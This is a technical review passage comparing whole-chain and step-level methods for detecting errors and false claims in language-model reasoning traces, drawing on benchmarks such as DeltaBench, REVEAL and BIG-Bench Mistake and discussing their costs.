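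Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares probes with prompting the model to evaluate its own statements. Self-evaluation had some success on short trivia answers, but its AUC was only 58 to 68 on long factual texts with two Llama models. The paper concludes that internal activity is a better guide, though the long texts were ordinary answers rather than reasoning chains.

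Results on thinking traces don't show the expected advantage for facts. In tests by Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues using full traces, the labelled probe scored 80.4 on TruthfulQA and 77.8 on multi-step factual questions, compared with 81.1 on mathematics and 82.8 on programming. The datasets differ in difficulty and the labels are for final answers, so this comparison can't rule out an advantage on single factual steps.

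### Why a consistent falsehood escapes

All of these detectors rely on some difference between how the model produces true statements and how it produces false ones. Suppose the model wrongly names Jim Abrahams as the director in every sample, with high probability and no hedging. The chains don't contradict each other, the answers match, and small changes to the activations don't change the answer. The scores would then be much like those for a film whose director it names correctly.

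More samples wouldn't help. If the model writes the false name 95% of the time, all five samples will contain it 77% of the time (0.95^5), the same as for a true name that the model writes just as often. Sampling measures how often the model makes a statement, which is a useful guide to its truth only when false statements vary more than true ones.

Probes have a somewhat better chance, because their training labels can come from outside the model. If a model repeats a popular misconception but its activations differ from those for a true statement, a probe can learn the difference. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests such misconceptions, suggest that this sometimes works. But there may be no difference if the model learned the false statement in the same way as its true ones.

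Checks based on a model's own uncertainty and internal activity are likely to miss outdated facts. A model whose training data end in 2024 may have learned a population figure for Texas that was correct then, and it may repeat that figure with confidence in every chain. Its internal activity would not reflect later growth, but a search for the current census estimate could reveal the error.

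## Long thinking traces in which the model corrects itself

Most of the methods described so far suit chains of three to ten sentences, in which each sentence makes a claim and later ones build on it. Thinking traces are longer and less orderly because they include guesses, false starts and corrections. The 1,236 traces in the DeltaBench benchmark average about 4,400 tokens, and the longest has more than 13,000. A verifier has to decide where each step begins and ends, whether a sentence makes a claim at all, and whether a false claim still counts as an error if the model later retracts it.

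### One wrong date and three verdicts

Suppose someone asks how old Albert Einstein was when he died, and a model writes this invented trace:

1. He was born in March 1879.
2. Maybe he died in the early 1960s.
3. No, he died in April 1965.
4. So he was 86.
5. Wait, he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto just before he died, and that came out in 1955.
6. So he died in April 1955, not 1965.
7. That makes him 76.

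The answer is right, but steps 3 and 4 are false. A strict step check judges every claim as written, even if the model later withdraws it. The alternative is to check only the claims the model has not withdrawn.

| Step | Strict step check | Check on surviving statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True |
| 2 | Guess, not checked | Withdrawn |
| 3 | False | Withdrawn |
| 4 | False | Withdrawn |
| 5 | True | True |
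| 6 | True | True |
| 7 | True | True |
| Verdict on the trace | Faulty | Sound |

A whole-trace judge returns only one verdict on a trace in which the model corrects its own error. It should accept the trace if its prompt asks whether the reasoning supports the answer, and reject it if the prompt asks whether the trace contains a false statement. Without instructions on this point, the judge would probably accept the trace because the reasoning is correct by the end.

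The strict verdict is more useful to someone who wants to know how often a model gets dates wrong, or who might copy a sentence from the middle of the trace. Someone who only wants to rely on the conclusion needs the verdict that accounts for corrections. But a verifier that runs while the model is writing can't wait for corrections. At step 4 the model hasn't yet withdrawn anything, and stopping it at the first false statement would also prevent it from correcting itself.

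Researchers label traces for training by different rules, mostly in mathematics. The labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) marks a step incorrect if later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it, even if the final answer is right. This addresses a weakness of repeated completion, since a model that is good at correcting itself will often reach the right answer from a false step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also labels the steps that follow an error. It marks a step incorrect if it builds on the error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. This rule marks steps 3 and 4 of the Einstein trace incorrect and steps 5 to 7 correct, whereas a dataset whose labels stop at the first error would leave steps 4 to 7 unlabelled.

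*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the trace as a graph that the model builds by adding, changing and deleting results, and proposes looking for errors only in the results that remain. Li, Song and colleagues used a similar rule when they told GPT-6 Astra to skip mistakes that the reasoning model had corrected itself.

It can be hard to tell which claims a model has withdrawn. If the Einstein trace had continued after step 4 with "So he lived through Kennedy's presidency", step 6 would remove the basis for that claim without mentioning the claim itself. A system that deleted every claim based on the 1965 date would miss a false statement that the model never withdrew.

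A model that writes "Wait" does not necessarily go on to correct itself. DeltaBench's annotators judged about 68% of the models' reflections useless, meaning that they didn't lead to the right answer. *First Try Matters* (2025), which examined what models write after their first candidate answer, found that training on traces with many reflections made the first answer more accurate but did not make models better at correcting a wrong one. A system that treated everything before a "Wait" as withdrawn would therefore discard many statements that the model had only re-checked and kept.

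### DeltaBench

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench from traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They first split each trace into steps at blank lines. Labelling so many small steps would have been very hard, so GPT-4 grouped them into sections, each covering one sub-task. A trace has 16 sections on average. The researchers divided any section of more than 50 steps again.

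Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects marked whether each section contained an error, and if so, where the first one was and how to correct it. Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks. Labelling cost about $15 per trace.

Labelling whole sections makes the work manageable, but a section of 30 steps with one wrong date gets the same label as one in which every step is wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* reports that the labels also leave out some errors that the model later corrected, and it relabels 13 of the traces for this reason. A verifier's flag on step 3 of the Einstein trace could therefore count as a false alarm under the original labels and a correct detection under the new ones.

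The questions cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Mistakes in stated facts, theorems and definitions made up 17.3% of the errors on the science questions, so the scores for finding faulty sections mostly measure how well verifiers find other kinds of error.

| Verifier | Type | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | LLM judge | 57% | 37% | 0.41 |
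| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 50% | 35% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 37% | 32% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 30% | 35% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 29% | 33% | 0.28 |
| o1-preview | LLM judge | 28% | 31% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 28% | 29% | 0.26 |
| Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B | Process reward model | 2% | 2% | 0.02 |

The F1 here is for faulty sections, calculated for each trace and then averaged. He et al. call it macro-F1, although it averages over traces rather than over the two classes. They selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so the results don't show how often a verifier would reject a sound trace.

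The best judges' lead over the process reward models depends on the threshold chosen. In the table, a process reward model flags a section that scores more than one standard deviation below the average. When He and colleagues instead set the threshold at the lowest 5% of scores, the smaller Qwen model reached an F1 of 0.46, higher than GPT-4-turbo's. They consider that figure inflated because the rule forces the model to treat a fixed share of scores as errors. Without any threshold, the section this model scored lowest was faulty in 49% of traces.

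The judges did much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models did worse overall, but their performance varied less with length. He and colleagues attribute this steadiness to the models scoring one section after another instead of the whole trace at once. Length may not be the only cause, since harder questions probably lead to both longer traces and subtler errors.

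Judges were also worse at finding errors in their own traces. DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on traces it had written than on those of other models.

All of these verifiers are now old. The step-by-step method ARES did much better on DeltaBench than a whole-chain judge. You et al., who developed ARES, also think the length of the traces confused the judge. The step checks had a different problem with the small Qwen3-4B, which accepted too many steps.

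DeltaBench's finding that reasoning models were no better judges than ordinary models may no longer hold. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), reasoning models were far better than GPT-4 at finding errors on BIG-Bench Mistake, an older test, and came close to the maximum score on some of its tasks. But those tasks involve logic, sorting and arithmetic, and the chains are much shorter than DeltaBench's traces.

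### Exploring is allowed, but false claims are not

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) has a rule for guesses and abandoned attempts. Proposing an approach, testing it and dropping it counts as exploration, not an error. A false claim made while exploring is an error, even if the model corrects it later or never uses it. For example, a model that tries conservation of energy and then gives up on it has made an error only if it applied the law incorrectly. In the Einstein trace, "Maybe he died in the early 1960s" would probably pass as exploration, and the first error would be step 3.

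They applied the rule to 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 hard physics questions. The solutions are in numbered steps, as requested, so they are tidier than raw thinking traces, though some still contain corrections. Nobody planted any errors. The researchers judged the answer and the reasoning separately, which allows four combinations.

| | No false step | At least one false step |
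|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

About 16% of the solutions with right answers (24 of 154) contained a false step. In 8 of these 24, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. One model, for instance, claimed that a matrix had rank one and several steps later calculated its rank correctly. Another 7 errors were in side remarks, and 7 were mistakes in numbers or algebra that didn't change the result. Only 2 undermined the argument for the answer. A check that ignores statements the model later abandons or corrects would therefore accept some of the 24 solutions that a check rejecting any false step would not.

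Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them by debating each other. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In an earlier pilot, six people labelled the same 18 solutions, which shows how often people agree.

| Agreement on | Between people (pilot) | Between people and AI |
|---|---|---|
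| Whether the answer is right | 93% | 96% |
| Whether there is a false step | 86% | 79% |
| Which step is the first false one | 43% | 51% |

The last figure for people and AI covers only solutions in which both named a step, and random choices would have matched 15% of the time. The columns come from different solutions, so the small differences between them mean little. How to treat exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in the pilot. If experts often choose different steps, a verifier's score for naming the first error will be low partly because the labels are uncertain.

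Eight other models then judged the complete solutions. These are the results for six of them when they did not have the right answer.

| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% |

The best judges are useful, but DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly everything. On average, the eight judges named the right step in only 26% of the faulty solutions. That average was 38% on the 19 solutions for which the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all agreed on the step.

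Many researchers give a judge the right answer to help it. Giving the answer raised the average detection rate by 30 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers. For the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps, the rate fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3), so there is no sign that the answer helped. The judges flagged 45% of the 8 solutions with repaired or exploratory errors when they didn't have the answer, and 36% when they did.

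Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges 82 solutions with wrong answers and told them that each answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Even the strongest judges were affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it had the false one.

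When the researchers instead gave the judge a wrong reference answer for each of 50 sound solutions, the share it flagged as faulty rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge placed the error in a middle step rather than in the conclusion. A judge that names a specific faulty step may therefore have first treated the solution as wrong and then picked a step to fault. Wrong reference answers also occur by accident, and the researchers found them in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

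### When a program can check every step

Experts disagree less about arithmetic than about physics, and for some artificial problems a program can decide whether the reasoning is correct. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that records which quantities each result depends on. Their program checks that a trace defines each quantity before using it, uses the right inputs, calculates correctly and ends with the quantity in the question.

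In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. The number of organs per manatee is 21 + 18 = 39. A trace that added 18 to the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would also get 39, so it would be invalid even though its answer was right.

The researchers trained models from scratch on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder ones.

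| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. Of these traces, 352 broke the required format so badly that the program couldn't read them. Another 384 passed every check on format and arithmetic, but nearly all of those used a wrong quantity somewhere. Someone reading such a trace without comparing it closely with the problem would see nothing wrong.

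The models are tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, and the problems are synthetic arithmetic. Calculations wrap around after 22, leaving only 23 possible values, so coincidences are common. In 234 of the traces with a wrong quantity, the quantity or the result happened to have the right value, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the mistake by zero. A false date or name is far less likely to leave an answer unchanged by luck, so the 31.6% doesn't carry over to facts. The traces also contain no false starts for the model to withdraw. The trend may still carry over, since a verifier that worked on familiar problems could miss more errors on harder ones if it took a right answer as evidence of sound steps.

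Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces that belonged to other problems. It never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. Most of its correct answers were on short problems, and a model trained to answer without any trace scored 88%, so the traces from other problems apparently contributed nothing to the answers.

### Whether presentation helps people find errors

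People might check a long trace better if it were organised first. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six trace formats with 50 participants. GPT-5 wrote the traces for arithmetic problems, logic problems and multi-step factual questions. The researchers planted one error in some of the traces and asked participants to name the faulty step, if there was one.

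| Format | False alarm rate | Planted errors located | Preferred overall by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Sub-problems solved in order | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Majority chain from several samples | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

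Plain reasoning worked best, but slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. Participants most often named the sub-problem format as the best for locating errors. It had the second-highest success rate but also produced the most false alarms.

The differences in false alarms could be due to chance. Each participant judged each format once, so the two error rates for a format are together based on at most 50 judgements. If half of the traces were sound, the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% would be about three false alarms. Chance is a less likely explanation for the much larger differences in how well participants located errors, but the formats also differed in length and wording, which may have contributed.

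For factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the sub-problem and template formats, so the 95.5% for plain reasoning comes entirely from arithmetic and logic. The traces averaged only 3.8 steps. The study did not test how people cope with hundreds of steps, or whether fading out the steps the model withdrew would help them check the rest or make them overlook false statements.

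## Experiments that judge the same material both ways

A fair comparison of whole-chain and step-level checking would give one judge the same chains twice and change only how it checks them. Several studies come close, but most also change something else, such as the wording of the prompt or how much the judge can write before its verdict. The studies disagree on which method is better.

### Facts and logic in REVEAL

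REVEAL, the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues that contains the Texas chain, provides the only one of these comparisons that is mainly about facts. Its questions come from four datasets. The questions in two of them require several pieces of general knowledge, those in the third are about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and those in the fourth require rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models, all long out of date, generated the 1,002 chains, which contain 3,360 steps, or about 3.4 per chain.

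Annotators labelled facts and logic separately. For facts, they saw a single step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and marked whether each paragraph fully supported the step, partly supported it, contradicted it or did none of these. For logic, they read the whole chain and judged whether each inference followed, assuming all the stated facts were true. Step 3 of the Texas chain therefore passes the logic check. Five people labelled each step. Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha just under 0.5 for both tasks (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Jacovi and colleagues left out another 224 chains, 18% of those labelled, because fewer than three people agreed on the label for some step.

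Of the 1,002 chains, 77.3% had at least one factual step without full support, and 18.5% had a logical error. Only 200 chains had neither problem.

Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of the unsupported steps by hand and found that 21 were true, so many of the unsupported steps were probably true. For 6 of those 21, the search had found only irrelevant paragraphs, and another combined two claims, only one of which the evidence supported. Since 38.6% of all factual steps were unsupported, about a fifth of the factual steps would be true but unsupported if this small sample is typical. One such step was "Cricketers do not kick field goals". A chain with that step counts as faulty, and a judge that accepted the step from general knowledge would lose marks.

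Four language models then judged the chains in two ways, with the same evidence each time. For the single verdict, the model read the evidence, the question and the whole chain, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". For the step verdicts, the model used separate prompts to judge whether each step was relevant, whether it was a factual claim or an inference, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it followed from the earlier steps. A chain failed if any of its steps failed the check for support or logic.

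All four judges had a higher macro-F1 when they judged each step than when they gave a single verdict on the whole chain. But 80% of the chains were faulty, which favours a rule that rejects a chain if any step fails. Rejecting every chain would have given a macro-F1 of 44.4, higher than three of the four judges achieved with a single verdict.

The last column shows the estimated macro-F1 if only 20% of the chains were faulty. The estimate uses approximate detection and false alarm rates, calculated from the published F1 scores for sound and faulty chains.

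| Judge and method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Macro-F1, 80% faulty (published) | Macro-F1, 20% faulty (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L, single verdict | 58% | 7% | 61.9 | 77 |
| PaLM-2-L, step verdicts | 80% | 14% | 76.4 | 79 |
| GPT-3, single verdict | 21% | 5% | 35.6 | 59 |
| GPT-3, step verdicts | 84% | 35% | 71.9 | 64 |
| Flan-PaLM, single verdict | 25% | about 0% | 39.4 | 65 |
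| Flan-PaLM, step verdicts | 86% | 70% | 58.1 | 41 |
| Flan-UL2, single verdict | 41% | 42% | 41.5 | 47 |
| Flan-UL2, step verdicts | 77% | 67% | 54.4 | 41 |

If most of the chains were sound, the lead of step verdicts would shrink from 14.5 points to about 2 for PaLM-2-L and from 36 to about 5 for GPT-3. For the two Flan models, a single verdict on the whole chain would be better. The mix of chains therefore explains much, but not all, of the published gap.

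The wording of the prompt may explain some of the rest. The whole-chain prompt ended with "The answer is:", followed by "Correct" or "Incorrect". A model could easily take this as a question about the final answer, but the labels depended on whether every step was supported. Each prompt included eight worked examples, or fewer if they didn't fit. The whole-chain examples had to contain the evidence for every step, so there was probably room for fewer of them.

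The data also suited step-level checking because most of the errors were of a kind that the judges could check well one step at a time. About four times as many chains had an unsupported fact as had a logical error, and the judges were better at comparing a step with evidence than at checking its logic. GPT-3, for example, had a macro-F1 of 81.4 for support and 59.4 for logic.

### Finding the first mistake in logic and arithmetic

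Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks that need almost no knowledge of the world in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 chains that PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. Human annotators marked the first mistake in the chains for the first four tasks and agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the labelling for the bracket task.

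The judge had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. In one setting, it read the whole chain and replied immediately with a step number or "No". In another, it read the chain so far and answered yes or no for the newest step. In a third, it also reasoned in writing about each step before answering. The table gives GPT-4's results, averaged over the five tasks.

| Method | Sound chains accepted | First mistakes located | Overall accuracy |
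|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 84% | 35% | 39.8% |
| Each step, yes or no | 78% | 50% | 52.9% |
| Each step, with written reasoning | 36% | 44% | 43.4% |

About nine in ten of the test chains contained a mistake, so the overall accuracy mostly reflects how well GPT-4 located mistakes. If its accuracy on flawed chains and on sound chains stayed the same on other data, reading the whole chain would be more accurate overall than answering yes or no for each step when more than about 70% of the chains were sound.

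Tyen and colleagues suggest that the step-level methods reject more sound chains because each extra response gives the judge another chance to report a mistake. False alarms accumulate in the same way under the all-must-pass rule. The effect of written reasoning also varied widely by task. With it, GPT-4 located 92% of the mistakes in the chains about swapped objects, but only 11% of those in the chains about working out an order.

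The advantage of checking each step was generally larger for the tasks with longer chains.

| Task | Average steps | Located, whole chain | Located, each step (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 42% | 42% |
| Swapped objects | 5.4 | 59% | 63% |
| Working out an order | 8.3 | 39% | 67% |
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 28% | 39% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 7% | 41% |

Part of the gap could come from how the judge had to answer rather than how much it read. The whole-chain judge had to pick one number from a longer list without writing any reasoning, while the step-level judge gave a simple answer for each step.

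The two methods differed less in predicting whether a chain's final answer was wrong. Tyen and colleagues treated any reported mistake as a prediction that the answer was wrong. GPT-4's weighted F1 score averaged about 76 when it judged the whole chain and 82 when it gave yes-or-no verdicts on individual steps. Predicting that every answer was wrong would have scored 78.

These results are from 2023. Reasoning models now score close to the maximum on some of the same tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current judges perform.

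### Choosing the best of sixteen chains

The strongest evidence for whole-chain checking comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained four verifiers from the same base model. Two of them return scores without written reasoning. The outcome reward model scores the whole chain, while the process reward model scores each step and uses the lowest score for the chain.

The other two verifiers write out a check first. The first ends its check with a single verdict on whether the answer is right. The second labels the steps in order, stops at the first one it labels wrong, and accepts the chain only if it labels no step wrong. Each verifier checks a chain ten times, and the chain's score is the average probability of a "Yes" verdict.

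The test used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, including law, history and biology. For each question, the verifier picked one of 16 chains. The table gives the percentage of picked chains that had the right answer, for chains written by two models. It gives the time per chain only for the Llama chains.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B chains | SmolLM3-3B chains | Seconds per chain |
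|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.2 | 48.4 | – |
| Score only, whole chain | 65.4 | 61.1 | 0.0005 |
| Score only, each step | 65.6 | 60.3 | 0.0005 |
| Written check, whole chain | 70.0 | 65.3 | 0.0571 |
| Written check, each step | 64.3 | 59.7 | 0.0306 |

The whole-chain and per-step verifiers did about equally well without a written check, but with one, the whole-chain verifier did better by almost 6 points on both sets of chains.

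Among the verifiers that only return scores, however, the process reward model chose better solutions in mathematics than the outcome reward model, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* had found in 2023. Lee and colleagues' comparison was better controlled than most earlier ones because the verifiers shared a base model and a set of human labels. For the outcome reward model, they counted a solution as right only if people had marked every step right. Among the verifiers that write out a check, the whole-chain one was slightly better even in mathematics.

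Poor step labels could explain the difference between mathematics and the other subjects. In the 14-subject test, the step labels came from Llama-3.1-70B, and Zeng and colleagues had confirmed only 70% of that model's "faulty" verdicts. When Lee and colleagues added random errors to the mathematics labels, the process reward model got much worse. But relabelling the MMLU-Pro steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the process reward model's score on the Llama chains by only 1 point and the written step checker's by 0.6. Unless the new labels were also poor, label errors explain only a small part of the gap.

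The training data for the written checks also differed. Lee and colleagues kept a written check only if its verdict matched the known label. A whole-chain check had to match one label, while a step-level check had to match every label up to the first error. About 51% of the whole-chain checks passed this filter, but only 28% of the step-level checks did, and the step-level set lost many of its long chains. A looser filter kept more step-level checks but raised the step checker's score by only 0.6 points.

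The step-level verifiers also did worse on longer chains. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average chain length and the gain over a majority vote was −0.61 for written step checks and +0.40 for written whole-chain checks. With so few subjects, the positive correlation could easily be due to chance.

All of these results measure whether the final answer was right. This matters for finding false statements because a chain can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, as 15.3% of the chains in ProcessBench did. Lee and colleagues found that step-level verifiers did especially badly on these chains, because the verifiers rejected them and the scoring counted each rejection as a mistake. Those rejections would be correct if the aim were to find chains with errors.

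The whole-chain verifier is also prompted to grade the solution by "verifying correctness step by step", so both written checks go through the steps. The main difference is that the step-level check rejects the chain if it marks any step wrong. The whole-chain verifier can accept a chain despite finding a mistake, if the model corrected the mistake or it didn't affect the answer.

Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains to test whether the whole-chain verifiers were only recognising right answers. The scores dropped sharply, so the verifiers were using the steps as well as the last line. This doesn't show that they would reject a false step in a chain with the right answer.

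### Logs of agents working together

A similar question arises when several language models work on a task as agents, each with its own role, such as browsing the web or reading files. The log of their turns is much longer than most reasoning chains and mixes reasoning with actions. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 such systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

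GPT-4o then looked for the error in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, binary search, it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error.

The table gives accuracy when GPT-4o did not have the right answer to the task. The short logs have at most 10 steps, and the long logs have 5 to 130. The token counts are for the long logs.

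| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% | 17,106 |
| Binary search | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% | 34,659 |
| One step at a time | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% | 87,720 |
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% | – |

Reading the whole log was clearly better for naming the agent. Reading one step at a time was better for naming the step on the long logs, but the difference was only a few logs. The percentages are consistent with about 57 long logs, so the step-by-step method found the right step in about five and the whole-log method in two. On the short logs, every method named the step less accurately than a random choice. When the methods were given the right answer, step-by-step accuracy on the short logs rose to 26%, while whole-log accuracy stayed at about 13%.

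*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the two measures can differ because an agent usually has several turns, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step. The whole-log method also improved faster when Zhang and colleagues counted near misses as correct. On the long logs, it came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 34% for reading one step at a time. The whole-log method would be more useful to someone who wanted to know roughly where to look.

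Another problem is that the step-by-step method stopped at the first mistake it detected, while the labels marked the decisive one. An early mistake may be harmless and a later one may cause the failure, so identifying the decisive mistake requires knowing what happened afterwards. Every log also came from a failed task, so the experiment doesn't show how often each method would report a decisive error in logs of successful tasks.

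Combining the methods worked best. GPT-4o first read the whole log to identify the agent at fault, then checked only that agent's steps one at a time. This raised step accuracy on the long logs to 12%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading. The result may not apply to newer judges, and 12% is too low to be very useful in practice.

### More stages of grading

A judge's work can be split into stages without giving each reasoning step its own verdict. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a study presented at ICLR 2026, compared the grades that different methods gave to competition mathematics with marks given by people. Three of the methods have several stages. In G-Eval, the judge turns the grading criteria into a list of evaluation steps before it gives a score. In Chain-of-Verification, the judge checks its own draft by asking and answering questions. In the third method, several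 judges debate.

All three consistently did worse than simpler strategies. The most reliable was a single pass in which the judge compared the student's solution with a reference answer. It was among the top three methods for all five models tested and the best for three of them.

This is evidence against adding stages for their own sake, but it doesn't test step-level checking, because the extra stages divide the grading rather than the solution. The best method also needs a reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues found that a wrong reference can make a judge reject sound solutions, and that a correct one doesn't seem to help the judge find false steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

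### What each method costs

The cost of step-level checking depends mainly on how much text the judge reads again. Suppose the question and instructions take q tokens, and the chain has n steps of s tokens each. The judge then reads this many tokens:

- one pass over the whole chain = q + ns
- each step with the chain so far = nq + sn(n + 1)/2
- each step by itself = nq + ns

The table shows the results for q = 500 and s = 50.

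| Method | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Each step with the chain so far | 7,750 | 302,500 |
| Each step by itself | 5,500 | 55,000 |

For the 100-step trace, supplying the chain so far with each step takes 55 times as much computation as one pass over the whole chain. A system can avoid most of this by storing its computations for text it has already read. Any evidence, worked examples, written reasoning and searches for evidence on each claim require further computation.

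A process reward model avoids the problem because it reads the chain once and gives a score at the end of each step, so the two verifiers without written checks took the same time in Lee and colleagues' test. Of the two with written checks, the step checker was faster than the whole-chain checker because it stopped at the first error it reported. The difference in speed would be smaller if most chains were sound, because the step checker would have to check every step.

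Stopping early probably also reduced the amount of text GPT-4o processed when it checked agent logs one step at a time. Rereading a 50-step log from the start up to each step would mean processing about 25 times as much text as reading it once. On the long logs, GPT-4o processed only about five times as much, which suggests that it often reported a mistake well before the end.

### Why the results disagree

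The table summarises the direct comparisons of the two methods. The number of prompts for REVEAL is an estimate from its counts of steps and paragraphs.

| Comparison | Date | Judge | Kind of error | Steps | Better method | Cost of checking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues | 2024 | PaLM-2-L, GPT-3 and two others | Unsupported facts, some logic | 3.4 on average | Steps | About 11 prompts instead of 1 |
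| Tyen and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4 and others | First mistake in logic or arithmetic | 5 to 25 on average | Steps | 5 to 25 prompts instead of 1 |
| Lee and colleagues, mathematics, score only | 2025 | Trained models | Wrong final answer | Not given | Steps | About the same |
| Lee and colleagues, 14 subjects, score only | 2025 | Trained models | Wrong final answer | 1 to 162 | Tie | The same |
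| Lee and colleagues, 14 subjects, written check | 2025 | Trained models | Wrong final answer | 1 to 162 | Whole chain | About half |
| Zhang and colleagues, responsible agent | 2025 | GPT-4o | Failed task | 5 to 130 | Whole log | About 5 times the tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues, decisive step | 2025 | GPT-4o | Failed task | 5 to 130 | Steps, by a few logs | About 5 times the tokens |

The kind of error explains most of the pattern. Step-level checking did better on labels that depended on a single step, such as whether a paragraph supported a claim or where the first mistake was, while whole-chain checking did better when the label depended on how the steps fit together, such as whether the answer was right or which agent caused a failure. The MontageLie results also fit this pattern, because its errors are in the order of events and the judges that read the whole text did better than one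 that checked single facts.

The exception is mathematics, where the process reward model was better at choosing right answers. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so finding a wrong step is good evidence that the answer is wrong. A false statement about the world often has less effect on the answer, as with the invented AFP result in the medical chain.

Chain length seems to have opposite effects in two of the studies, but they measured different things. In Tyen and colleagues' tasks, checking each step tended to help more when the chains were longer. That study mostly measured whether a judge could find a mistake, and a judge checking the whole chain has more to search when the chain is long. In Lee and colleagues' test, step-level verifiers got worse with length. That test measured whether the verifier accepted chains with right answers, and each added step is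 another chance for a step-level verifier to reject such a chain by mistake. For long chains, step-level checking could therefore be better for finding errors and whole-chain checking better for choosing answers.

The judge's age matters because older and newer models tend to make different mistakes. When GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM gave a single verdict on each chain in REVEAL, they accepted nearly every sound chain but missed at least three quarters of the faulty ones. GPT-3.5 did the same in the test by Ling and colleagues. Splitting the chain into steps helps these judges because it makes them flag more chains. The newer judges that Mittal and Arike tested already flagged many sound solutions in a single pass, so flagging more would help them less.

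Some of the comparisons also gave the step-level judge more computation. In REVEAL and BIG-Bench Mistake, it used several prompts for each chain, while the whole-chain judge used one. A fairer test would let the whole-chain judge read the chain several times and take a vote. NCV ran this test on mathematics problems, and checking assertions individually, once each, still beat a vote of eight whole-chain readings, so the extra computation doesn't explain the whole advantage there. REVEAL has no such test, so it is unclear how much of its gap would remain if both methods used the same amount of computation.
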